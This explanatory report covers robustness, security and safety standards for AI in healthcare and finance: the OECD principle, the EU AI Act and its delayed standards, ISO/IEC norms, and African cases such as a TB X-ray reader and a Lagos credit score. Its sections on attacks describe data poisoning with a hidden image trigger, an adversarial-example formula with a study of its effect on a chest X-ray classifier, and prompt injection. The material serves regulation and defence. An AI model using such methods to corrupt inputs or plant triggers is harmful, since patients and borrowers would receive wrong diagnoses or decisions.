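# Robustness, security and safety standards for AI in healthcare and finance, with African cases

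## What robustness, security and safety mean, and how standards work

Hospitals, banks and phone companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to read X-rays, advise clinicians, flag suspicious payments, decide who gets a loan and match a customer's face to an identity card. A wrong output can harm someone's health or lose them money, so health and finance authorities want systems that keep working when conditions change, withstand attack and do not harm people. These qualities are hard to check, and laws, technical standards and regulators exist to make checking possible. The difficulty is clear in many African countries, where clinics and banks often run systems that others built for use elsewhere.

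The usual reference point is Principle 1.4, "Robustness, security and safety", of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) is a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, none of them African. Under the current text, from May 2024, AI systems should function appropriately throughout their lifecycle, in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, and other adverse conditions, without posing "unreasonable safety and/or security risks". People should be able to override, repair or retire a system that risks undue harm. Another clause covers the integrity of information. The 2024 revision also moved record-keeping and risk management, which are most of the means of achieving these goals, into Principle 1.5, on accountability.

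Forty-seven jurisdictions, including the European Union, endorse the principles, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*. Endorsement is a political commitment with no legal force. The text also doesn't specify which risks are "unreasonable". The OECD's explanatory page, *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, refers readers to existing consumer protection law on that question and leaves governments to decide how far such law covers AI.

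### Three properties and one X-ray reader

Robustness is how well an AI system maintains its performance when inputs, users or conditions differ from those in its development. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes a similar definition from an international specification: the ability of a system to "maintain its level of performance under a variety ...". NIST is now revising the framework that includes this document. AI security is the protection of a system, its data and its surroundings against deliberate attack. Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to people, whether from a fault, misuse or an attack. NIST's definition of safety covers property as well as life and health, which matters for finance.

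Usage is looser than these definitions suggest. On its explanatory page, the OECD counts resistance to digital attack as part of robustness. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's guide to attacks on AI, notes that specialists in such attacks often use "robustness" to mean the ability to withstand them. A buyer should ask what a supplier means by a "robust" model, since the word may refer to the sense defined above or to resistance to attack.

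A program that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis (TB) might give each image a score between 0 and 1, and clinic staff would then send everyone above a chosen score for a laboratory test. The program would be robust but insecure if it stayed accurate in every clinic in a country but ran on a server with a factory-set password, where an intruder could change the results. A well-protected program would still not be robust if it lost accuracy on the scarred lungs of former miners because its training images included none.

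A program with neither weakness can still be unsafe, because people act on its output. In *Do as AI say*, a 2021 experiment, physicians read chest X-rays accompanied by written advice. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made the physicians' diagnoses significantly worse under either label. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, a 2025 radiography study, used real AI output. Correct feedback raised readers' accuracy by 13.4%, while wrong feedback cut it by 4.8% overall and by 9.6% among students. The program's mistakes matter more when readers are less experienced, and clinics tend to want such programs where experienced readers are scarce. Conversely, a fragile program can be fairly safe if it rejects blurred images and passes them to a radiologist.

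### How the reader goes wrong

Two numbers describe the program's errors. Sensitivity is the share of TB cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of people without TB that it clears. Both depend on the decision threshold, the score above which an output counts as positive. Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 people, of whom 200 have TB. At a low threshold, the program has 95% sensitivity and 60% specificity, so it finds 190 cases, misses 10 and sends 3,920 people without TB for a laboratory test. At a higher threshold, with 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity, it misses 30 cases and sends 1,960 people without TB for a test. The better threshold depends on how many tests the laboratory can run and what happens to patients the program misses.

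A larger problem is that both numbers depend on the images tested as well as on the program. Engineers call a difference between the images in training and the images in use distribution shift, or drift when it grows over time. Developers can check for its effects through external validation, which tests the program on people or data from outside the setting where they worked. For *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad (2026) trained a conventional image classifier on one public TB collection and measured its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random TB image above a random image without TB (0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect). The AUROC was 0.999 on held-back images from the same collection but 0.629 on two outside collections, one from China and one from the United States. Removing images that might have appeared in more than one collection and retraining the classifier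 narrowed the gap but did not close it.

Thresholds transferred no better. The same researchers took four models that match images to written descriptions, set each model's threshold for 95% sensitivity on one collection, and applied it unchanged to four other sets of images. Sensitivity stayed at 95% or above in four of the sixteen trials, and in two of those the model reached that level by flagging more than 95% of the people without TB. The comparison group also mattered. One model's AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.647 when patients with other illnesses replaced healthy people as the non-TB group, and people who come to a clinic with a cough are seldom healthy. These were research models tested on old images, none of them African, and not every TB label had laboratory confirmation. The figures do not predict how any commercial product will perform in Lusaka, but they show that a maker's score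 on its own data is not evidence that the product will perform well there.

Models can perform worse at a new hospital partly because of what they learn from their training images. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven kinds of model on each of four large public collections of chest X-rays and found that performance dropped substantially on the other three. They also trained a model to identify which collection an image came from, and it was almost always right. Images from different hospitals differ in details such as text markers, scanner settings and the tubes in intensive-care patients, and a model can use these details as shortcuts to a diagnosis that fail at other hospitals.

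Attackers can produce errors on purpose. Vassilev and colleagues sort the methods by stage. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with training data so that the finished model behaves wrongly, for instance by teaching it to call any image with a small white square in the corner normal. In an evasion attack the model is already in use, and the attacker alters an input, making what researchers call an adversarial example. One standard recipe for an image *x* is

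*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ *J*(θ, *x*, *y*)),

where *y* is the right diagnosis, θ stands for the model's internal parameters and *J* measures its error. The gradient ∇ₓ*J* shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would increase the error. The attacker then shifts every pixel by the same tiny amount ε in the harmful direction.

Gabriel and Yusuf (2026), in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, tried this kind of attack on a chest X-ray classifier, with Nigerian primary care in mind. A shift of about 2% of the brightness range, invisible to the eye, cut accuracy from 89.3% to 62.0%. Blurring the images as a defence lowered it further, to 34.7%. The test set held only 150 images, all from a public collection, and the attack requires access to the model's internals. Still, the result is consistent with other research. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based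 Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) cites several comparisons that found such models vulnerable, some even after defensive training, and notes that an attack built on one model may work on another. The experiment does not support Gabriel and Yusuf's suggestion that ordinary image compression or scanner differences may already do similar damage. Unlike random noise, an adversarial shift pushes every pixel in the most damaging direction at once, and they did not test ordinary noise of the same size.

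### From principle to certificate

Between the OECD's sentence and a working clinic lie several steps, each with different people in charge.

| Step | Who acts | What it means for the X-ray reader |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Governments, in a body such as the OECD | AI should be robust, secure and safe |
| Law | A parliament, or a regulator with delegated powers | Nobody may sell diagnostic software without evidence that it performs as claimed |
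| Standard | Committees of makers, users and officials in a standards body | A method for measuring sensitivity and specificity, sometimes with a minimum |
| Test | The maker, a laboratory or a research group | A trial on images from clinics that supplied no training data |
| Certificate | The maker itself, or an outside assessor | A finding that the product, or the maker's management, meets the standard |
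| Monitoring | The maker and the clinic, under the regulator's eye | Logs of missed cases, and a fresh check after each update |

Global Trade Alert compared national AI rules and found that countries set different requirements under Principle 1.4, including licensing, testing, data security and outright bans. Even countries that chose the same requirement differed in the details.

A technical standard is voluntary by default. NIST's guide to attacks, for example, carries a notice that it has no force of law. A standard becomes binding when a law or regulator requires it, or when a buyer writes it into a contract. For a small software firm, buyers' contracts may matter more than legislation. A regulator can also write its own document, call it a standard and impose it on every firm it licenses.

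*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes an arrangement in European law that is halfway between voluntary and compulsory. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies for a standard to support a particular law, such as the AI Act. If the Commission then cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and a maker who follows it is legally presumed to meet the law's corresponding requirements. The maker may still prove compliance another way, but this is harder because an assessor must then judge the maker's own method from scratch.

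Conformity assessment is the check, by the maker or an outside body, that a product meets a standard. It works best when two laboratories running the same test get the same result. This is difficult with AI because, as Bisconti and Galisai point out, the same model can give different outputs for the same input, and its makers keep updating it. They propose that standards require a measured property, such as sensitivity, to stay within stated limits when testers vary the conditions, rather than require identical outputs. A standard would also have to define which later changes require a new assessment, because otherwise a certificate may describe a version of the software that clinics no longer use.

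### Standards for organisations, standards for products

Some standards govern how an organisation works, and others govern what a product does. To be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, a company must show an auditor that it assigns responsibility, assesses risks and follows up on problems. A product standard sets requirements such as how many TB cases the product must find and among which patients. The two are easy to confuse in a sales brochure. A company that manages risk well can still sell X-ray software that performs badly in Malawi, and a company that sells good software can lack the processes to notice if an update breaks it.

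Standards can also be horizontal, covering AI in general, or sector-specific, covering one field. Bisconti and Galisai argue that horizontal standards can require risk management, documentation and robustness tests but cannot set performance limits that suit every field, because a miss rate that is tolerable in filtering social media posts would be intolerable in diagnosis. A sector standard would add these limits to the general test methods, for example a minimum sensitivity and specificity at a stated level of disease. The argument is sound, but the TB results above suggest that a sector standard must also name the patients, the comparison group and the threshold. Otherwise, a model that scores 0.999 on data from its original setting will pass even if it performs poorly elsewhere.

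Health and finance had their own regulators long before AI, because in both fields the customer cannot judge the product and may learn of a failure too late. A medical device authority mostly approves individual products. A financial supervisor licenses an institution and then monitors it for as long as it operates, partly because one bank's failure can spread to others. Financial supervisors usually treat AI as a matter of model risk, the risk of loss or harm from decisions based on a wrong or misused model. Health rules therefore lean towards product performance, while financial rules lean towards the firm's own controls. Bisconti and Galisai warn that where a digital regulator is also involved, each authority may assume that another is responsible for a given control.

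### Conditions in African countries

Foreign data is the condition that affects most systems. Much of the field trains its models on the four collections that Rafferty and Rajan used, which come from the United States and Spain. Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, writes in the university's *The Indispensable Shield* that African datasets are often small and fragmented, so retraining on local data would not quickly solve the problem. The mismatch between foreign and local data also varies by region. For example, HIV changes how TB looks on an X-ray and is far more common in southern Africa than in the north or west of the continent.

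A change of language can make a chatbot less accurate, just as a change of scanner can for an AI system that reads X-rays. Gabriel and Yusuf wrote 20 short patient cases in standard English and in Nigerian Pidgin and asked two language models for a diagnosis. A general-purpose model got 16 right in English and 13 in Pidgin. N-ATLAS, built for Nigerian languages and accents, fell from 17 to 11. Twenty cases prove little about either model, but they are enough to show that a model built for local use still needs local testing. A developer in Tanzania, where most people speak Swahili, has an easier task than one in Nigeria, which has hundreds of languages.

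Where power and internet connections are unreliable, robustness also depends on equipment. A program that sends each image to a distant server stops working when the network fails, however accurate it is, and few accuracy tests count the hours when it gave no answer. Nearly every household in Egypt or Tunisia has electricity, while most in Chad or Burundi do not, and conditions at a capital city's hospital may differ greatly from those at a clinic two hours away.

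*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports that American and Chinese companies often supply the AI models and cloud services used in Africa. A national authority may then be unable to inspect the training data or learn of an update before it arrives. It may also have few staff. The paper, which reviews national strategies and the African Union's continental strategy, finds that only 26.8% of the states measured showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI.

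Small regulators often use reliance, which means drawing on another authority's assessment to reach their own decision. This saves scarce expertise, but it suits some questions better than others. A foreign assessor can establish once, for all regulators, whether a maker controls its software versions and encrypts its data. But only a test on miners in Lesotho can establish whether the X-ray reader finds TB among them.

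## The European Union's AI Act and its technical standards

The European Union (EU) regulates the robustness, security and safety of AI in health, finance and many other fields through a single law, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, places light duties or none on most AI, and keeps its strictest requirements for high-risk systems. Anyone who wants to sell a high-risk system in the EU will first have to show that it meets these requirements. They do not apply yet, partly because the technical standards behind them are late. They start in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

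Most duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system (or pays someone to develop it) and supplies it under its own name. An organisation that uses the system in its work is a deployer and has fewer duties. For the tuberculosis (TB) X-ray reader described above, the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

### What Article 15 requires

Under Article 15, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its lifecycle. It must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and withstand attempts by outsiders to alter its use, outputs or performance. The provider must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. If the system keeps learning after sale, the provider must limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs shape later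 training. For example, if a lending model wrongly refuses people from one district, there will be no repayment data from them to correct the error.

The article contains no test, metric or limit. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, call its provisions vague and note that the Act itself acknowledges a lack of agreed measurement methods. They argue that a claim of robustness means little until someone specifies which aspect of performance must stay stable and which changes it must survive. In symbols, a complete claim would look something like this:

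*m*(baseline) − *m*(*c*) ≤ δ for every condition *c* in a set *C*,

where *m* is a measure of performance, *C* is the set of conditions the system must cope with and δ is the largest acceptable drop. Article 15 fixes none of the three.

Whether a model counts as robust can depend on the choice of *C*. The TB classifier that Akhtar and colleagues trained is almost perfectly robust if *C* holds only images like those in its own collection, but its AUROC drops by 0.37, more than any sensible δ, if *C* includes the two outside collections.

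Other articles add duties on risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight and monitoring after sale. The provider must pass a conformity assessment and put the CE mark on the system before selling it.

### Diagnosis, credit, insurance and fraud

An AI system is high-risk under the Act if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and product law requires an outside assessment. European medical-device law requires this for most diagnostic software, so the X-ray reader would normally be high-risk. A system can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives credit scoring that could deny someone a loan as an example.

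European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the current dates.

| System | High-risk? | Reason | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic software | Usually | Medical device that needs an outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Credit scoring of individuals | Yes | Use listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance | Yes | Use listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
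| Fraud detection | Not automatically | Annex III excludes it from the credit-scoring entry | No date, unless another entry covers the system |

Okoro and Radeljić (2026) point out in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* that the system's intended purpose matters, not the technology inside it. A model that checks bank transactions for signs of fraud is outside the credit-scoring entry. If the bank starts using the same model's output to judge who can repay a loan, that is a listed use, and the bank may have taken on a provider's duties.

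The classification also does not always match the potential harm. A false fraud alert can freeze the account that holds someone's wages, which may hurt them more than a refused loan. Article 15 does not apply to fraud detection, although privacy, consumer protection and banking laws do.

### How a standard gains legal effect

A harmonised standard gains its presumption of conformity in several steps. The Commission first sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, two of the three recognised European standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI writes the drafts. Bisconti and Galisai explain that "shall" marks a requirement in these drafts and "should" a recommendation. An annex matches the standard's clauses to articles of the Act, and independent consultants check the match. National standards bodies from 34 countries, none of them African, comment on the draft and later vote on it.

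After these bodies approve a standard, the Commission reviews the text and, if satisfied, adopts a decision that cites it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman. The presumption of conformity begins only then. Under the Commission's request to the standards bodies, it applies only to the parts of Articles 9 to 15 that the cited standard covers. A provider that follows a cited standard on cybersecurity would therefore still have to prove by other means that its system is accurate.

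The presumption of conformity is a rule about evidence, and makers must still comply with the Act. If an AI system that reads X-rays missed far more cases than its instructions stated, its maker could not satisfy the authorities just by showing a certificate.

### Missed deadlines and a postponed law

In May 2023, the Commission asked for the standards to be ready by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline, and then a second one in August 2025. In October 2025, their technical boards agreed on emergency measures, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the boards aimed to have the standards available in the last quarter of 2026.

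The rules for Annex III uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 through an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law also postponed the rules for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to its preamble, the late standards, along with delays in setting up national authorities and assessment systems, made compliance more burdensome than expected.

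Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that Brussels has only gained time. Her main complaint is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and a later date does not change that. But providers also lacked time, so the delay would help them if the standards arrive before the new dates. The record so far gives little reason to expect that they will.

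By October 2026, one standard had been published, EN 18286 on quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, it was adopted on 12 July 2026 and cited in the Official Journal on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. It is therefore a harmonised standard in the full legal sense.

EN 18286 supports Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates its effect in claiming that "This standard changes everything". The October 2025 draft, which iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reproduces in part, has clauses on management responsibility, validation, suppliers, changes to the system, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it concerns how an organisation works, and following it does not by itself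 give a provider a presumption of conformity with Article 15.

After the amendment, medical devices remain subject to both the Act and their own legislation, but with less duplication. A maker can add the Act's quality management requirements to the system it already runs for medical-device law. The Commission may also exempt devices from particular AI Act requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection. For 18 months from 27 July 2026, assessors who already approve medical devices may, under certain conditions, also assess the AI in them. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the high-risk rules apply to devices, so assessors who want to continue will need designation under the Act. If too few apply in time, device makers could face another delay even if the standards are finished.

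### The cybersecurity draft

Of the three properties in Article 15, cybersecurity has the most advanced standard. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), has the number prEN 18282, in which "pr" marks a text that is not yet a standard. It went to the national bodies for comment, a stage called the enquiry, in May 2026. It covers evasion attacks and data poisoning, which here includes tampering with data that the system looks up while in use. It also covers:

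- **Model poisoning:** tampering with a ready-made component that the provider builds into its own model.
- **Confidentiality attacks:** studying a model's outputs to reconstruct its training data, find out whether a particular person's record was in that data, or copy the model.
- **Exploitation of model flaws:** taking advantage of weaknesses in the model itself.

A separate clause covers generative AI. The draft also defines prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a chatbot instructions that override its intended use, sometimes by hiding them in a document the chatbot will read.

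Under the draft, a provider first establishes where the system will run and which data and components need protection. It then identifies weaknesses, matches them to threats and decides which risks matter. For each relevant attack, it chooses measures to prevent it, detect it, respond to it, repair the damage and limit the consequences. It tests the result, including with simulated attacks, and documents everything. The testing clauses also cover what an attacker might know, which can change a test's result. For example, Gabriel and Yusuf's attack on a chest X-ray classifier requires access to the model's internals, so a test that assumed an attacker without such access might miss it.

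The draft lets providers use another measure and justify it in their documentation when a technique is not reasonably attainable. This is realistic, because defences against evasion are immature and the blurring that Gabriel and Yusuf tried made matters worse. However, two certified products could have very different levels of protection as a result.

The draft leaves ordinary IT security to conventional standards. For example, an intruder who changes TB results through a server's factory-set password has not attacked the model, so the draft does not cover that problem. A hospital with old computers and shared passwords would gain little from a product's resistance to adversarial examples alone. Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers the wider security of digital products, and a system that meets it counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements as far as the two overlap.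 But medical devices are exempt from that law, so makers of diagnostic software cannot use it to meet Article 15.

### The risk management draft

The second draft, prEN 18228, is CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). It also reached the enquiry stage in May 2026, and DIN, Germany's standards body, took public comments on it until 11 November, according to DIN's own *AI Risk Management* (2026). The draft defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and it covers harm to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety.

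For the X-ray reader, a provider would first define the intended purpose, such as screening adults in clinics that have a laboratory. It would then identify foreseeable misuse, such as a clinic using the reader on children or treating a negative result as final, and trace how each hazard could lead to harm. For example, poor images might lower the score of a patient with TB, who would go home untreated and infect others. The provider would estimate the risk, compare it with criteria set in advance, and reduce it if necessary, perhaps by making the software reject poor images. It would then judge the remaining risk, test the system and keep collecting information after sale.

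Whether a risk is acceptable depends on criteria that the provider writes. The draft requires "objective criteria for risk acceptability but does not specify acceptable risk levels". In the earlier example of a TB clinic, one threshold missed three times as many cases as the other, and this rule excludes neither. The provider must take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, which should prevent absurd choices but would still leave it wide discretion.

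The draft also excludes risks to the organisation itself. A bank that follows it would examine how a bad credit model harms applicants, while financial supervisors would still oversee the bank's own losses from bad loans. The bank could therefore comply with the draft but not with the supervisors' rules, or the reverse.

### Accuracy and robustness, the missing drafts

Accuracy and robustness originally shared one draft, prEN 18229-2. AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, still uses that number in its non-binding guide to robustness, which it offers to firms until harmonised standards exist. The numbering has since changed. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists part 2 as transparency. Accuracy is now part 4 and robustness is part 5. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* project page gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for work on both parts and shows no draft of either.

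Work on cybersecurity standards is thus well ahead of work on robustness, although the errors in the TB studies mostly arose without an attacker. A robustness standard would be the natural place to require tests on images from other hospitals, but it has been a separate project for only four months. A related draft on evaluating computer vision systems, prEN 18281, may help makers of X-ray software, but it is also unfinished.

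### Can a general standard set a threshold?

Even finished standards may not contain the numbers a hospital or bank would want. StandICT's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the accuracy part as "not specific to any particular sector", and Bisconti and Galisai argue that such a standard cannot set error limits that make sense everywhere. Two makers of X-ray software could therefore follow the same standard, accept different miss rates and both benefit from the presumption of conformity. A buyer could not tell from their certificates which product misses fewer cases.

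Tamponi and colleagues show that even the choice of test varies between similar systems. They compare two published studies of image classifiers that detect disease. One classifier looked for kidney cancer in tissue slides, and its developers tested it against six kinds of adversarial attack, each at three strengths. The other looked for signs of TB in X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, China, and its developers checked how it performed on American images. Both teams could report a robustness test, but the tests measured different things, so neither can replace the other. Tamponi and colleagues explain the difference by the setting in which each system would be used. That explanation is reasonable but incomplete, because X-ray classifiers are vulnerable to attacks too, and a provider free to choose its own test conditions may leave out the ones its product would fail.

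Bisconti and Galisai respond by proposing standards built in layers. The general standard would define families of tests, such as tests on unfamiliar data, and leave each sector to fill in the details. A clinical profile would add minimum sensitivity and specificity, and require the model's confidence estimates to stay accurate across demographic groups. A rail profile could use the same tests with different limits, so laboratories would need only one set of tools and skills. Tamponi and colleagues would add a catalogue, for each field, of the changes a system must withstand, and an online collection of test methods that providers help to update. The collection would be easier to keep current than a printed standard, though providers have an interest in proposing tests that their own products pass.

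Official opinion on sector-specific AI standards is mixed. Tamponi and colleagues cite a report by the European Commission's research centre that favours a few general standards, with sector rules only when strictly necessary. The Commission's formal request for standards was more open to specifications for particular fields. The European Union's amending regulation goes further for regulated products. Under it, the Commission should request standards that combine the AI Act's requirements with those of sector laws, such as the one on medical devices. These should build on the cited AI standards, most of which do not exist yet. Credit scoring and insurance are not regulated products in this sense, so the plan does not cover them.

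Numerical limits are feasible for TB software, at least, since the World Health Organization has set some, but it is hard to choose the population to which they apply. Suppose software with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity screens 10,000 people. If 2% have TB, it correctly flags 180 and wrongly flags 1,960, so about one flagged person in 12 is ill. If 0.1% have TB, it correctly flags 9 and wrongly flags 1,998, so one in 223 is ill. A committee thinking of the second population might demand higher specificity and accept more missed cases, which could be the wrong trade-off in a country with a lot of TB.

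Credit is even harder, because sensitivity and specificity require outcomes for both accepted and refused applicants, and a lender never learns whether those it refused would have repaid. A banking profile could still require a test on new kinds of borrower, or a limit on how far performance may fall before the lender stops using the model. Sector profiles are therefore worth having in both fields, but one written for Europe would need new numbers, and possibly new tests, before an African regulator could rely on it.

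### How the Act affects African firms

The Act can apply to a firm with no office in Europe. Okoro and Radeljić studied its effects on organisations in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt by applying the same business scenarios to each country. Their work was a desk study, so it shows how the law could apply but not how many firms it has affected.

An African company that sells an AI system in the EU under its own name is a provider under the Act like any other. The Act may also apply when the system stays in Africa but its output is used in the EU. Okoro and Radeljić's examples include a ranking of job applicants produced in Johannesburg for a European employer, and a fraud alert from Nairobi that staff in an EU operations centre review. The boundary is unclear because neither the Act nor official guidance explains in detail when someone "uses" an output in the EU. For example, it is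 doubtful whether a European manager who happens to see an African subsidiary's scores on a shared dashboard is using them in this sense. A system within the Act's territorial scope is also not necessarily high-risk, so the Nairobi fraud alert could meet the territorial test and still not be subject to Article 15.

The Act may affect many more firms through contracts. A Kenyan company that labels X-rays for a European software maker does not become a provider just by doing this work. But the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that compliance requires. The labelling company may have to record where its data came from and allow audits. European customers may also ask for more than the law requires, and Okoro and Radeljić advise suppliers to separate legal requirements from a customer's own preferences before they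 sign. A large supplier can follow this advice more easily than a start-up with one European client.

The last channel is an African bank or hospital buying from a European vendor. If the buyer uses the system only at home and no output goes to the EU, that use does not by itself bring the buyer under the Act. The buyer may still benefit from documents the vendor prepared for Europe, such as those covering test results, known limitations and security measures. Okoro and Radeljić suggest that a bank that cannot get enough information should record the gap, seek a remedy in the contract, restrict the system's use or formally accept the risk.

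Those documents are limited because the Act ties a provider's evidence to the system's intended purpose, including the context and conditions of use. An AI reader intended for European hospitals needs evidence for European hospitals. A Zambian health ministry that wants more could ask the maker to name Zambian clinics in the intended purpose and supply matching tests, but it would have to secure this through its own purchasing rules or regulator.

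### A Lagos credit score in a European loan

Okoro and Radeljić mention a credit score that a company produces in Lagos and an EU lender relies on. Suppose the lender is in Lisbon and wants to lend to recent Nigerian migrants, who have no credit history in Portugal. A Lagos financial technology company scores them from their Nigerian bank and phone records, using a model it built and supplies under its own name.

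The company is probably a provider under the Act, because regulators could treat the service as the sale of a system in the EU, and the lender uses its output there in any case. Having a loan officer read each score before deciding would not necessarily change this, since the score still informs the decision. The system is high-risk because its purpose is to judge whether individuals can repay. After the amendment, the company has until 2 December 2027 to comply with the high-risk rules, rather than the August 2026 date that Okoro and Radeljić give.

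By then the company needs a representative in the EU, a risk management process, suitable training data, technical documentation, logs and a design that lets staff oversee the system. It carries out the conformity assessment itself, because the Act does not require an outside assessor for credit scoring. The lender must monitor the system, suspend it if necessary and make sure that any data it enters are relevant and representative. If the lender puts its own brand on the score or substantially modifies the model, it may become the provider. Nigeria's data protection law and banking rules can supply some of the paperwork, such as records of the personal data the company holds, but they do not settle any of these questions.

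Article 15 is the hardest requirement to meet because the model was trained on data from people who earn and spend naira in Nigeria, and it will score people who earn euros in Portugal. Regular airtime purchases may predict repayment in Lagos but be much less predictive after a borrower moves abroad. The company can measure this distribution shift only with repayment records that the lender holds, so the contract needs to provide for sharing them. EN 18286 would help the company organise its testing and monitoring, but it would not specify how large a drop in accuracy is acceptable, and no cited standard yet does. Unless one arrives in time, the company will have to devise and defend its own method, and it may have to meet whatever requirements the lender sets in its own questionnaire.

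If a Nigerian bank used the same model on borrowers in Lagos, with no output going to Europe, the Act would not apply to that use. The company could reuse its procedures and logs, and a Nigerian regulator could ask to see them. But repayment records from migrants in Lisbon would be of little use in judging how well the model scores a market trader in Kano.

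## International AI standards and their adoption by African standards bodies

The European committees share much of their work with two organisations in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Both have national bodies as members, including many from Africa. Their joint subcommittee, SC 42, writes most of their AI standards. An African hospital or regulator that wants an AI standard today will mostly choose among ISO and IEC standards, a European security standard and an American framework.

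### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI. According to ISO (2023), it suits organisations of any size that develop, provide or use AI. The standard follows a repeating cycle called Plan-Do-Check-Act.

Suppose the maker of the TB X-ray reader follows the cycle. It identifies a risk, such as missing TB in people with HIV, puts someone in charge of it and sets a target. Staff then collect images and run tests, managers compare the results with the target, and the company fixes any shortfall before starting again. An auditor checks minutes, test reports and records of corrected faults for evidence that this happens, but does not test the program on X-rays. The company also chooses the target, so it can have an exemplary management system and still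 make a poor product, for example if it aims to find 70% of cases and finds 72%.

The organisation also decides which activities the system covers, as IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* (2024) explains. A bank might include its customer chatbot but leave out its credit model, so a buyer should check a certificate's scope before relying on it. ISO/IEC 42006, a companion standard (ISO, 2025), sets requirements for the firms that issue the certificates, which should make their audits more consistent.

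### Proving that small changes do not matter

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers neural networks, the type of model behind most image and language systems. Part 1 (ISO, 2021) surveys the available methods for assessing their robustness. Part 2 (ISO, 2023) covers formal methods, which prove mathematically that a property holds for every input in a range, whereas an ordinary test tries only some of them.

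The main property is stability. For a classifier *f* and an input *x*, it says that

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ is the distance between the two inputs. In other words, nobody can change the answer by altering the input by ε or less.

A much simplified TB reader might take two measurements from an X-ray, each between 0 and 1: how cloudy the upper lungs look (*x*₁) and how uneven their texture is (*x*₂). It flags a patient when

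3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ ≥ 3.5.

A woman whose X-ray measures (0.6, 0.6) scores 4.2, so the program flags her. We measure the distance between two X-rays as the larger of the differences in the two measurements. The most harmful change of size ε lowers both measurements by ε, which lowers the score by 7ε. She stays flagged as long as 4.2 − 7ε ≥ 3.5, or ε ≤ 0.1. This one calculation covers every X-ray within 0.1 of hers. The property fails at ε = 0.15, where an X-ray at (0.45, 0.45) is a counterexample because it scores 3.15.

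A real network has thousands of inputs and many layers, so the worst case is much harder to find. One technique, abstract interpretation, passes a whole range of inputs through the network at once and calculates limits on the output. When those limits are too loose, it produces neither a proof nor a counterexample. ISO lists "inconclusive" as a possible outcome and acknowledges that formal methods can be hard to scale.

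Stability is suited to the ordinary variation between two X-rays of one patient, who may stand at a slightly different angle the second time, but it does not cover a change of hospital. If another hospital's scanner makes lungs look less cloudy and more even, the same woman might measure (0.4, 0.4) there and score only 2.8. The program would clear her, and this would not contradict the proof, because the new image is 0.2 away from the old one, which is more than the proof covers. Her result also doesn't apply to other patients. A man at (0.5, 0.51) scores 3.54, and a change of 0.006 could be enough to clear him.

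A change of population is worse, because an answer can be stable and still wrong. Suppose a patient has both HIV and TB, but the X-ray shows little, at (0.2, 0.3). The score is 1.8, so the program wrongly clears the patient, and no change of 0.24 or less would alter that. This is the program's only wrong answer about these patients, and it is also the most stable. A program that cleared every patient would pass the stability test for any ε.

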